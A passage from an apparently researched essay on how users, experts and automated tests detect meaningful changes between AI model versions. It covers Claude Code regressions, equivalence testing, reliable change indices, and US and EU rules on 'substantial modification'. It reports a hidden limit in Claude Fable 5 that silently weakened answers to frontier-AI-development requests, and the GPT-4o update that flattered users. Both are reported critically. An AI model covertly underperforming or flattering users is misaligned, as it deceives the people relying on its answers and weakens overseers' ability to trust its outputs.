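The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by staff. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Employees were therefore using a slightly different product from customers. The company took more than a week to find the cause.

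Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer, along with the related code needed to understand it. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered a single bug that engineers already knew about, and it did not measure how many false alarms the newer model would raise on sound code.

**The length limit.** On April 16, Anthropic added a system-prompt line that limited the length of final replies and capped the text between Claude's actions at 25 words. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating users' complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

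When a company runs many evaluations, one may drop by chance, but this one dropped for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so chance is a less likely explanation. Here a test identified the harmful change, but engineers ran it only because users had complained.

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, published an analysis that appeared to show Claude Code reading fewer files before it edited them, making more mistakes and needing more help. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that she was probably misreading part of the data. He said Anthropic had stopped displaying the model's full reasoning but had not reduced it.

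The dates suggest neither side had the whole explanation. The decline Laurenzo reported ran from late February into early March, so it began before any of the three changes Anthropic later confirmed. Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft found Claude Code sloppy for two weeks even with effort set to maximum. The lower default effort can't explain that, but the memory bug might, since Nolan's article appeared four days after the fix.

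Some of the users who turned out to be right were still dissatisfied. Fortune (2026) describes complaints that Anthropic had "gaslit" them, and one user doubted that the company had found every problem. In response, Anthropic decided to have more staff use the exact public version of Claude Code. It also decided to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to gradually release changes that might reduce intelligence after a longer trial. It improved its code reviewer and opened an account on X to explain product decisions.

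### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a limit that it did not intend users to notice. When someone asked for help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, software would make Claude's answer less effective. Anthropic could do this by modifying the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations, or applying a small amount of extra training, according to the original description quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). The user would still get an answer from Fable 5, with no sign of the change.

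Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. An auditor would need about 10,000 random replies to catch behavior that rare even once, and would then have to recognize the weakened answer. If the affected organizations sent an average amount of traffic, at least 30% of their requests would have been affected. Companies building AI models probably send far more than average, which would lower that share.

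Even an expert in one of those organizations would have found the limit hard to detect, because she would have had to know how good the full answer would have been. The natural comparison was Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, but only selected partners could use it. She might well have blamed a weakened answer on the difficulty of the problem.

People learned of the limit from a passage in the system card, Anthropic's 319-page document about the model's testing and safeguards. Readers were discussing the passage online within hours of the release. No one appears to have discovered the limit from Claude's answers.

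Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company set the limit because it worried about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. According to a statement in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company hid the limit because people can probe a visible safeguard for ways around it, so making one robust takes time. Anthropic believed that a hidden safeguard could be narrower, would seldom affect harmless requests, and would let it release the model sooner.

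Goldman (2026) collected the objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Some of the objections were about the secrecy. Nathan Lambert called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said that this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Willison objected to a model that silently corrupts its replies to slow down research its maker dislikes.

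Other critics opposed the limit itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so AI would advance anyway and power would become more unequal. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, feared that the limit would affect people applying AI to diseases such as cancer. Anthropic said the limit would leave the vast majority of AI research unaffected.

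The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* accepts only one of the two objections. It considers Anthropic's reasons for refusing to help competitors legitimate but calls the hidden version a serious mistake.

Anthropic agreed to end the secrecy but kept the restriction. On June 10 it announced that requests caught by the safeguard would visibly go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that software using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. It apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and revised the system card the next day. The company now also defended the restriction on grounds of national security. For example, it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their AI chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

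Anthropic warned that once the limit was visible, more harmless requests might trigger it while engineers refined the software. Fable 5's visible safeguards already sent 20.9% of attempts on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line programming tasks, to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3% on the benchmark, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5. But users who see a notice no longer have to judge from the quality of an answer whether something has changed.

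### Comparing the cases

The table treats the three Claude Code changes separately. For Fable 5, the last column counts the time until Anthropic announced the reversal.

| Change | Who or what raised the problem | Who or what found no serious problem | Time in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Some expert testers, then the public | Benchmarks and A/B test users | 4 days before the rollback began |
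| Claude's serving faults | Users | Anthropic's evaluations | Up to 30 days |
| Claude Code: lower effort | Users | Internal tests, which found a slight loss | 34 days |
| Claude Code: memory bug | Users | Code reviews, automated tests and staff use | 15 days |
| Claude Code: length limit | A broader evaluation, prompted by complaints | Several weeks of narrower tests | 4 days |
| Fable 5's hidden limit | Readers of the system card | Nobody is known to have tested for it | 1 day |

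The longest delay followed a change that Anthropic had measured and announced. Better detection would not have shortened the delay, because the company already knew quality had fallen slightly and had judged the loss acceptable. By contrast, a sycophancy evaluation might have stopped the GPT-4o update before launch, and a wider set of tests could have caught the length limit.

In the companies' accounts, neither a model judge nor a two-sample test gave the first warning in any of these cases. That may reflect which methods the companies were using more than what these methods can detect. A two-sample test would probably have flagged the GPT-4o update, but it would also have flagged the earlier updates that caused no outcry.

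### Complaints that did not hold up

These cases are a biased sample that makes users look like very good observers. Companies usually publish a detailed explanation after they find a fault, but they probably don't publish most of the investigations that find none. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison (2025) thought one of Anthropic's 2025 faults was notable because complaints of worse quality often turn out to be unfounded.

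Suppose a company has a real fault in 10 weeks out of 100. Complaints surge in nine of those weeks, but also in 30 of the 90 weeks without a fault, so only nine of the 39 surges (23%) point to a real fault. If the company publishes accounts of only those nine, users will appear to have been right every time, and the faulty week without a surge will be missing. Published incidents therefore supply neither a hit rate nor a false-alarm rate, and calculating users' sensitivity (d') requires both.

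OpenAI's investigation of Codex in October 2025 is a rare published case in which users' main complaint, that the assistant was steadily getting worse, did not hold up. In the forum thread *Codex is rapidly degrading*, one user called it "almost unusable even for the smallest tasks", and others agreed. But the thread mixed several complaints. Some people said the program kept hanging, one asked whether there was an outage, and another objected to OpenAI's rules about what its models may do. Many people saying "me too" can therefore suggest a single widespread fault when there are several unrelated ones.

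Tibo and the team found only small faults. They attributed the complaints to these faults and to gradual shifts in behavior, some of which new features had encouraged. One such feature was compaction, which shortens the history of a long session so that work can continue. Users may have correctly noticed that their results were getting worse but mistakenly concluded that the model itself had declined.

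Even that verdict was incomplete. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the outside developer johnzfitch traced another fault to a security measure that ran whenever Codex started. It had reached users on October 1, 2025, so it was already present during OpenAI's investigation. The developer reported the cause and a way to reproduce it on January 8, 2026, and a fix followed the next day. The case shows that a company can look hard for a problem and still miss one, though it does not show that this fault explained the earlier complaints. Researchers who count every unconfirmed complaint as a false alarm will make users look less reliable than they are.

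A fairer test would include changes whether or not anyone complained about them. The provider could list every update in its internal records, add an equal number of dates on which it changed nothing, and count the complaints that followed each. Outsiders could try something similar with the 37 suspected API changes that Chauvin and colleagues found, although some of those might be false alarms.

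## When a detected difference matters

Anthropic and its critics agreed that the lower effort setting made Claude Code slightly worse, but they disagreed about whether the shorter wait was worth it. Settling such a dispute requires a number for the smallest difference that should change a decision, and a reason for choosing that number.

### What patients call worthwhile

Doctors faced this problem when they began to measure quality of life with questionnaires. A large enough trial can show that a drug raises the average score by a tenth of a point, but patients may not care about a change that small. In *Measurement of Health Status* (1989), Jaeschke, Singer and Guyatt defined what researchers now call the *minimal important difference*. It is the smallest change in score that patients perceive as beneficial and that would justify changing their treatment, provided the side effects and costs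 are acceptable.

They estimated it from three studies of people with chronic heart or lung disease. Patients rated their breathlessness, fatigue and mood on seven-point scales at different times, and also said how much better or worse they felt overall. Among those who reported a small overall change, scores had changed by about half a point per question, which became the estimate. Researchers call the overall rating the *anchor*, because it ties the scores to something patients can judge.

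A company could anchor a chatbot's scores in the same way. Suppose people use a new version for a week, and those who call it "a little worse" completed 86% of their tasks, down from 90% with the old version. Four percentage points could then be the smallest drop that matters. But this estimate is only as reliable as people's judgments of change. Patients have to remember how they felt weeks earlier, and the people in Mohanty and colleagues' experiment could not tell whether a search tool had changed since the previous round.

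How large a difference must be to matter can depend heavily on whether clinicians or patients judge it. A patient can't feel blood pressure fall by 5 millimeters of mercury, but doctors consider that drop important because large trials link it to roughly 10% fewer heart attacks, strokes and similar events. Conversely, a doctor who looks only at lung tests may see no change in a patient who can climb the stairs again.

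Some researchers use no anchor and instead set the threshold for a meaningful difference at a fraction of the scores' standard deviation, often half. This requires no extra questions, but the result depends on who is in the study. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 in a mixed group of patients and 0.6 in a group with similar symptoms, the threshold is 0.6 for the first group and 0.3 for the second. A half-point change would then count as meaningful only in the second group, even if patients in both groups experienced it the same way.

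### Testing for equivalence

Once a company has chosen an equivalence margin, it needs evidence that the real difference is smaller than that margin. An ordinary two-sample test can't provide this, because its null hypothesis is that the versions are the same, and a small study will often fail to reject that even when they differ. In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the difference is at least as large as the margin, so rejecting it is evidence that the difference is smaller.

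The usual method is to run two one-sided tests. Let d be the new version's rate minus the old one's, and m the margin. The tester uses one test to rule out a fall of m or more (d ≤ −m) and the other to rule out a rise of m or more (d ≥ m). If both are ruled out at the 5% level, the tester concludes that d lies between −m and m. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for d lies between −m and m. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% chance of error at one end.

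Suppose a company wants to know whether an update makes its chatbot refuse more harmless requests, and sets a margin of one percentage point in advance. The old version refuses 800 of 20,000 requests (4.0%) and the new one refuses 920 of 20,000 (4.6%). The rise is 0.6 points, with a standard error of

√(0.040 × 0.960 / 20,000 + 0.046 × 0.954 / 20,000) = 0.00203

or about 0.2 points. The 90% interval is 0.6 ± 1.645 × 0.203, which runs from 0.27 to 0.93 points and fits inside the margin. The test against a rise of one point gives z = (1 − 0.6) / 0.203 = 1.97 and p = 0.024. The test against a fall of one point succeeds easily, with z = 7.9.

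An ordinary test on the same data gives p = 0.003, so the rise in refusals is also real. The two results are compatible because the rise is smaller than the minimum the company had decided to act on. The table shows all four combinations of the two tests.

| Requests per version | Refusal rate, old and new | 90% interval for the change, in points | Difference detected? | Equivalent within one point? |
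|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4.0%, 4.6% | −0.1 to 1.3 | No | No |
| 20,000 | 4.0%, 4.6% | 0.3 to 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| 20,000 | 4.0%, 5.5% | 1.2 to 1.8 | Yes | No |
| 20,000 | 4.0%, 4.1% | −0.2 to 0.4 | No | Yes |

A company that tested only the 5,000 requests in the first row would be right to report "no significant difference," but it would have no grounds for calling the versions equivalent. The company also has to choose the margin before seeing the data. Otherwise it could look at the third row, choose a margin of two points, and call those versions equivalent too.

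The upper and lower margins can differ. For requests to help build a weapon, a company might accept a large rise in refusals but almost no drop.

### Gains and losses that cancel out

An equivalence test on an average can't show whether the individual answers stayed the same. Cacioli, whose comparison of repeated and single-pass testing appeared in the first section, examined this with the *reliable change index*. Jacobson and Truax developed the index in 1991 to check whether a therapy patient's score had changed by more than measurement error would explain. Cacioli applied it to 2,000 multiple-choice questions in physics, law, psychology and economics, and asked each model every question ten times:

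RCI = (p₂ − p₁) / S, where S = √(SEM₁² + SEM₂²) and SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers that the old and new versions gave to one question. SD is the spread of these shares across all questions, and r measures how closely the results from half of the attempts match those from the other half. Cacioli counted a change as reliable if the index was above 1.96 or below −1.96. For the Llama models S was 0.085, so a question had to gain or lose at least two correct answers out of ten for the change to count as reliable.

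| | Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Questions that reliably improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Questions that reliably worsened | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Questions with no reliable change | 78.7% | 72.0% |
| Median size of a reliable change | 5 answers in 10 | 9 answers in 10 |

Both updates raised the average by less than three points, but performance improved on many questions and worsened on many others. About half of the questions for Llama and two-thirds for Qwen were always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly by both versions, which accounted for much of the stability. More physics questions worsened than improved for Llama, and the same happened with law questions for Qwen, so a lawyer who upgraded Qwen because of its higher average could have ended up with a worse assistant.

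The figures for Llama need some caution. The percentages in the table come to 426 changed questions, a total Cacioli uses elsewhere, but he also reports that 321 questions improved and 270 worsened, which adds up to 591. The index also applies one estimate of error to every question, and the many questions with constant answers make that estimate small. If both versions truly answer a question correctly half the time, their scores will differ by two or more answers in ten about half the time by luck alone. Cacioli reports that using separate estimates for easy and hard questions increased the number of reliable changes. The Qwen result is safer because luck almost never moves a question by nine answers.

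Cacioli also shuffled the version labels 1,000 times to estimate what chance would produce. Qwen's 254 worsened questions did not exceed the resulting limit of 299, but this may not be evidence that the losses are noise. If all ten answers to a question move together, as the description suggests, swapping the labels only turns a loss into a gain of the same size. The shuffle would then test whether losses outnumber gains, not whether the losses are real.

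A reliable change may still be unimportant. Besides using their index, Jacobson and Truax checked whether the patient had moved out of the range typical of people in therapy and toward that of healthy people. A benchmark question has no equivalent of recovery, so someone still has to decide which newly wrong answers matter.

### A threshold taken from human listeners

*Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (Luo, Lu and Salam, 2026) uses separate thresholds for detection and importance. It tests whether eight models that take speech directly, instead of a transcript, give worse answers to frustrated users. A model whose answers stay the same may be handling the frustration well, or it may have failed to recognize it.

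The researchers produced 353 spoken tasks in four versions each, combining neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated synthetic voice. To check whether people could hear the difference in voice, they had ten listeners judge short excerpts from 50 tasks with neutral wording. The listeners judged the speaker frustrated in 56% of the excerpts with a frustrated voice and 25% of those with a neutral voice, a gap of about 31 points. Nine listeners did significantly better than guessing, with gaps of 26 to 38 points, while the tenth had a gap of 8.

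Luo and colleagues therefore counted a model as perceiving frustration if its own gap exceeded 10 points, a level that only the nine successful listeners had passed. No model passed it for the voice, where the largest gap was 3.4 points, but all of them did for the wording, with gaps of 41 to 75 points. Any threshold between 3.4 and 40.6 points would have given the same results.

Under the second threshold, the accuracy of a model's answers counted as changed only if it moved by more than 5 points and the 95% interval excluded zero. By this rule, the frustrated voice affected one model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, which became 7.7 points more accurate, and the frustrated wording affected none. Luo and colleagues call the models' stable accuracy under frustrated wording "genuine robustness" because the models had perceived the frustration.

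That conclusion is stronger than the test allows, because a model can pass just because its results are uncertain. With frustrated wording, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite lost 3.9 points, with an interval from a loss of 7.8 to no change. It would not have passed an equivalence test with a 5-point margin. The researchers also do not connect the 5-point margin to anything users would gain or lose. They describe it as a way to separate practically relevant effects from small ones, and they show that at most one model would change category under any other value.

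A company could go further and set the equivalence margin at the just noticeable difference, ignoring every change too small for people to detect. This is reasonable for features that matter only when people perceive them, such as the warmth of a synthetic voice. It is a poor rule for accuracy, because a change in accuracy can matter even when people don't notice it, just as a change in blood pressure can.

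### Who is inside the average

The overall average may have hidden a difference in the voice study too. Frustrated wording lowered Muse Spark 1.3's accuracy by only 0.7 points overall, but by 10.1 points on tasks that test whether a model follows instructions exactly. The study made 32 such comparisons, so one or two would look significant by chance, and this may be one of them. If the drop is real, a 5-point margin on the overall average would have missed it.

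In the invented refusal test, a small rise in the overall rate could hide a severe change. The rise from 4.0% to 4.6% could mean slightly more refusals on every subject. It could also mean that refusals jumped from 4% to 64% for 1% of requests and did not change for the rest. Both cases would produce the same overall rate and the same verdict of "equivalent". If that 1% came from people asking what to do after an overdose, the company would want to withdraw the update at once.

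Testing each important group separately, with its own margin, would reveal the jump. The company can set a group's margin by dividing the number of extra failures it would accept by the number of requests in that group. With ten million harmless requests a week, a margin of one percentage point allows up to 100,000 extra refusals, which may be tolerable if the refused requests were only for limericks. If 10,000 of the requests concern overdoses and the company would accept at most ten more refusals among them, the margin for that group is a tenth of a percentage point.

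Stricter margins require far more data. If the versions are truly the same, with refusal rate p, an 80% chance of showing equivalence takes about

n = 17.1 × p(1 − p) / m²

requests per version. At a refusal rate of 4%, a one-point margin takes about 6,600 requests and a margin of a tenth of a point takes about 660,000. Few companies could collect that many realistic questions about overdoses. But if the old version refused only 0.1% of them, about 17,000 would be enough. So a company that wants tight guarantees for a dangerous subject may first have to make the failure rare.

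### When rules treat a model as changed

Laws and company policies also have to identify which changes matter, because some changes trigger new duties. None of the rules in the table uses a statistical margin or users' reports of whether they noticed a change.

| Rule | Operative words | What triggers the duty | Who judges first |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" | Not defined | The developer |
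| New York, RAISE Act | The same words | Not defined | The developer |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | "substantial modification" | An unplanned effect on compliance, or a new purpose | The provider |
| EU guidelines, a provider's own updates | "same model" | No update creates a new model | Nobody needs to |
| EU guidelines, changes by another company | "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk" | Capability or risk, with computing power as the indicator | The company making the change |

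California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. Computing power determines only which models the law covers. The threshold is more than 10^26 training operations, as McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) explains.

The law leaves the meaning of "substantially modified" to developers. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it decides that a model has been "substantially modified enough" to need a new report. The developer must also comply with its framework, so a stricter standard is easier to violate. Developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less don't have to publish a framework. They must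 still report on substantially modified models, but they don't have to explain how they identify them.

Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet this requirement. In announcing it, the company also proposed a federal law under which developers would update their system cards "if models are substantially modified", but did not suggest what should count as a substantial modification.

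New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, copies California's wording almost exactly. The governor signed the final amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Assembly's version of that amendment, published by the New York State Senate, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and counts computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model that starts below the threshold can cross it through updates. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation, and a developer's failure to follow its own framework counts as a violation.

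Both states are concerned mainly with catastrophes, and this affects which modifications a developer is likely to consider substantial. New York's definition covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An update that gave a million people slightly worse medical advice, one conversation at a time, could do great harm without coming close to meeting that definition.

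The EU AI Act uses the term "substantial modification" for changes to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. Article 3 defines it as a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. That assessment is the check a system must pass before sale, so a provider can keep a later change from counting as a substantial modification by planning for it there. If another company makes a substantial modification, it may take on the provider's duties, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. Most of these rules do not apply yet, because the deadline for systems in areas such as employment and education has moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

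The models behind chatbots come under separate EU rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's guidelines, in the copy published by PPC Land (2025), treat everything a provider does to a model after its main training run begins as part of "the same model's lifecycle". By that standard, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew did not create a new model. An earlier draft would have counted a model as new if its provider's changes used more than a third of the original training compute, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. The final version applies that test only to changes made by other companies, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

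When the provider updates the same model, it must still keep the documentation current. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also assess that risk continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. These duties avoid some arguments about whether an update was big enough to count, but the provider still decides how thoroughly to test each update.

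Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the modification causes a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator is the same threshold of a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for others. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold. It also notes that the guidelines are not legally binding, although it bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

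Computing power is a practical trigger because a company can estimate it before starting work, and a regulator can check the figure later without judging any replies. The Commission reasons that a modification of this size will change a model significantly. That is plausible, but smaller modifications may do so too. Compressing a model to 4 bits flipped 12.6% of the answers in Kübler and colleagues' tests, and the rule wouldn't cover that compression if it involved little or no training. Capability and risk are closer to what matters, but they make poor triggers for testing because a company has to test the model to learn whether they have changed.

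Developers have tried to avoid this circularity in their policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment once a model had used four times as much effective compute as the last one assessed, or had accumulated six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Effective compute counts gains in efficiency as well as raw computing. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 set a goal of evaluating models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised these documents. A time-based trigger can at least prompt an evaluation after a long series of small updates, none of which would look substantial alone.

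After the complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic adopted a different trigger for testing and promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt. This requires more testing than evaluating only large changes, but nobody has to guess beforehand which changes are large. A trigger based on computing power would have missed the instruction limiting the length of Claude's replies, because adding it took no training.

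## Arguments for each observer and rules for combining them

California and New York let a developer judge first whether it has substantially modified its own model, and the EU's rules mostly do the same. The developer can rely on its users, on experts or on automated tests. There are arguments for relying on each, but each has weaknesses that the others only partly make up for.

### The case for users

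Users live with the effects of an update, and they know what they want from the model. Engineers working on hard problems could judge whether a shorter wait made up for worse code better than Anthropic could from averaged test results. Autonomy is another argument for letting users decide. If a user understands that a warmer chatbot is less accurate, prefers it anyway and bears the risk alone, it is hard to see why an expert should overrule her.

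Those conditions are often not met. People in OpenAI's A/B test preferred the flattering GPT-4o, but they had not accepted its drawbacks, because nobody had told them about any. Users may also overlook a difference that matters to only some of them. Many people would treat ibuprofen and acetaminophen as interchangeable, but Fromer and Lemley mention that ibuprofen, unlike acetaminophen, is dangerous for people who take blood thinners.

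Sometimes the person at risk is not a user. A manager may be happy with a chatbot that sorts job applications, while the applicants it wrongly rejects never see its output. The California Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969). Sandra Elmore noticed that her new Rambler shimmied at 60 to 65 miles an hour. Her husband drove it, could barely detect the shimmy, and did not think it was worth taking the car to a garage. Before the car had gone 2,800 miles, it threw up sparks, swerved across the road and hit another vehicle. An engineer testified that the drive shaft had come loose before the crash.

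The court held that the people in the other vehicle could sue the manufacturer and the dealer without proving negligence, just as a buyer could. It added that bystanders deserve, if anything, more protection than buyers, because a buyer can inspect a car and choose a reputable maker. The rejected applicants are in the bystanders' position because they cannot switch to another chatbot. The manager's satisfaction is no evidence that the update treated them well.

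### The case for experts

Experts can name changes that users only sense or miss. They can also follow up on a suspicious answer, which a fixed benchmark can't do. In 2025 the AI researcher Vinay Chaudhri based a proposal in *Nature* on this ability. Briefly's *We need a new Turing test to assess AI's real-world knowledge* quotes his complaint that models can pass the main professional exam in finance and still do badly at simple tasks given to junior analysts. He calls this a "proxy failure", meaning that the test doesn't measure the skill it is meant to. His remedy is the "Sunstein test", named after the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which an eminent specialist interviews the model at length.

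*A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) also suggests that a few hours with an expert can reveal more than benchmark scores. Unlike the judge in Alan Turing's test, who tries to tell a machine from a person, this expert knows that they are examining a program and learns how it works. An AI specialist can join the subject-matter expert.

A reply in *Nature* accepted that such interviews check technical proficiency but objected to using them to judge trustworthiness. According to Briefly's *Panels of peers are needed to gauge AI's trustworthiness*, the reply warned against "anointing a select group of elites" as arbiters when AI systems already reflect the goals of the few people who build them. The two sides are partly answering different questions. A panel of ordinary people would probably not notice that a chatbot had misstated a rule of contract law, and Sunstein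 has no special authority to say how much legal risk a tenant should accept from a chatbot.

Neither proposal was designed for comparing versions. Interviews pose an added problem because no two follow the same path, so an expert who finds the new model weaker may have asked it harder questions. The developer could check this by sometimes giving the expert the same version twice without saying so, though each trial would take hours.

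Experts are also few, and they can be uncertain about basic things. For *InterviewPlayground* (2026), researchers had a language model play interview participants with assigned traits, and three experienced qualitative researchers rated the transcripts. On how well a participant understood the questions, the raters' agreement was 0.46, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and their median rating agreed with the assigned trait at 0.52. The researchers list five of the six traits as ones the experts could identify. They leave out memory, which the bug in Claude Code damaged.

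People with the same training may overlook the same things, and a developer's staff may share its assumptions about what the product is for. Staff testers also have reasons not to delay a launch.

### The case for automated observers

Automated tests offer scale, consistency and sensitivity, and only they can check every update, including those considered too minor to announce. But if a test rewards agreement, running it on another million replies will make the result more precise without correcting that bias.

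Someone always chooses what a test measures. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes several hundred hours of interviews in which experts explained their judgments of AI-generated work, so that automated judges could apply the same criteria. The interviewers looked for standards that recurred across experts, to keep any one person's views from dominating. This precaution is sensible, but it could also filter out a warning that only one expert knew to give. Someone also had to choose the experts and the qualities to evaluate.

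Using a test to decide therefore gives the decision to whoever designed it. That may still be better than relying on an executive's impression, because outsiders can inspect a published measure and object to it.

### Does the legal reasoning carry over?

In *Gorham*, the ordinary buyer's perception was the test because the silversmith lost a sale only when a buyer mistook one spoon for another. Some harms from AI are similar. Suppose a reseller promises one model and secretly serves a cheaper one. The wrong is deception, so the relevant questions are what the user thought she was buying and whether she would have paid for the substitute. An expert can't answer either question by judging the two models equally good.

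However, her failure to notice doesn't excuse the reseller, just as the buyers' confusion didn't excuse White. *Gorham* therefore doesn't support a developer that defends a secret change by saying that ordinary users can't tell the difference, because the deception worked precisely because they couldn't tell.

Hidden dangers can hurt people regardless of what anyone believes about the product, so the user has no special claim to judge them. The better observer is whoever can detect the danger. Product liability is a closer legal model here, and Fromer and Lemley note in passing that lawyers in that field have also disputed whose view should count.

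The leading California case is the California Supreme Court's *Soule v. General Motors* (1994). Terri Soule's ankles broke in a collision in which a wheel of her Camaro came loose and struck the floor under her feet. California lets an injured person prove that a design was defective in either of two ways:

- Under the *consumer expectations test*, the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.
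- Under the *risk-benefit test*, the dangers of the design outweigh its benefits, considering the cost and feasibility of safer alternatives.

The court limited the first test to cases that users can judge from everyday experience. Ordinary drivers know that a car should not explode while idling at a stoplight, and the manufacturer cannot use expert testimony about the design's merits to defend against such a claim. But an ordinary driver has "no idea" how a car should perform in every possible crash, so Soule's jury should have considered only the risk-benefit test. The court still upheld her $1.65 million award because the mistake had probably not affected the verdict.

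A plaintiff who chooses the wrong observer can lose, as happened in *Harcourt v. Tesla* (California Court of Appeal, 2026). Four days after Mallory Harcourt bought a Model X, her two-year-old son climbed in, put it in gear and drove it into her, breaking her leg and pelvis. The car had no start button and would move once the key fob was inside. Harcourt relied only on the consumer expectations test and gave up the risk-benefit test, so neither court weighed the design's risks against its benefits. The trial judge said she "may be right" that the car was defective, but ended the case because ordinary consumers could not have formed expectations about such an unfamiliar set of controls and safety features. The appeal court agreed.

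A chatbot could fall on either side of this line. People don't need expertise to expect that it won't encourage suicide, but they probably have no settled expectation about how often it should disagree with them over a month of conversations, or how a change in training might affect that. The people suing OpenAI over GPT-4o plead both tests, according to McGuireWoods (2025), alleging that the model was less safe than ordinary consumers expect and that its risks outweighed its benefits when safer designs were feasible.

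Courts have not yet said which test fits. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let a design-defect claim against the chatbot company Character Technologies proceed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) explains that the judge separated the system's design from the content of individual messages. The case settled before any ruling on the merits, and in early 2026 the California court hearing one of the main OpenAI cases had not decided duty, defect or causation, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. That February, another California order grouped twelve cases whose complaints include ChatGPT's "sycophantic design", the National Law Review reports. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count eight further suits that state attorneys general announced on one day in October.

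Even a clear ruling would only partly settle the question about updates. Product liability law concerns whether a product is safe enough, so a new version could pass both tests while being noticeably worse than the old one.

### What a failure to notice can prove

A more general objection is that a better observer might always notice more. In the *Academica*, a dialogue by Cicero, the character Lucullus argues that someone who knows two different things well enough can always tell them apart. Eggs look alike to most people, but poultry keepers on the island of Delos could tell which hen had laid one. Cicero's counterexample is a hundred wax seals stamped by the same ring. He adds that appealing to a rare skill is a poor defense of ordinary people's senses.

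Lucullus's argument is a good reason never to treat an observer's failure to tell two models apart as proof that they are identical. People who often used chatbots could recognize AI-written articles that others took for human writing, and tests of token probabilities detect changes that no reader could see. Observers may also improve with practice, even when the two models stay the same. A report that two versions were "indistinguishable" therefore needs a date as well as a named observer. A developer should also keep the old version, or at least a large sample of its replies, so that people with better methods can compare the two later.

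Most decisions don't require identical models. Someone choosing between two versions has no reason to care about a difference unless it affects what they need from the model. An observer can show that the versions differ by less than an equivalence margin on a measure somebody cares about. A better instrument may later reveal other differences, and someone will then have to judge whether those matter.

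### Counting votes

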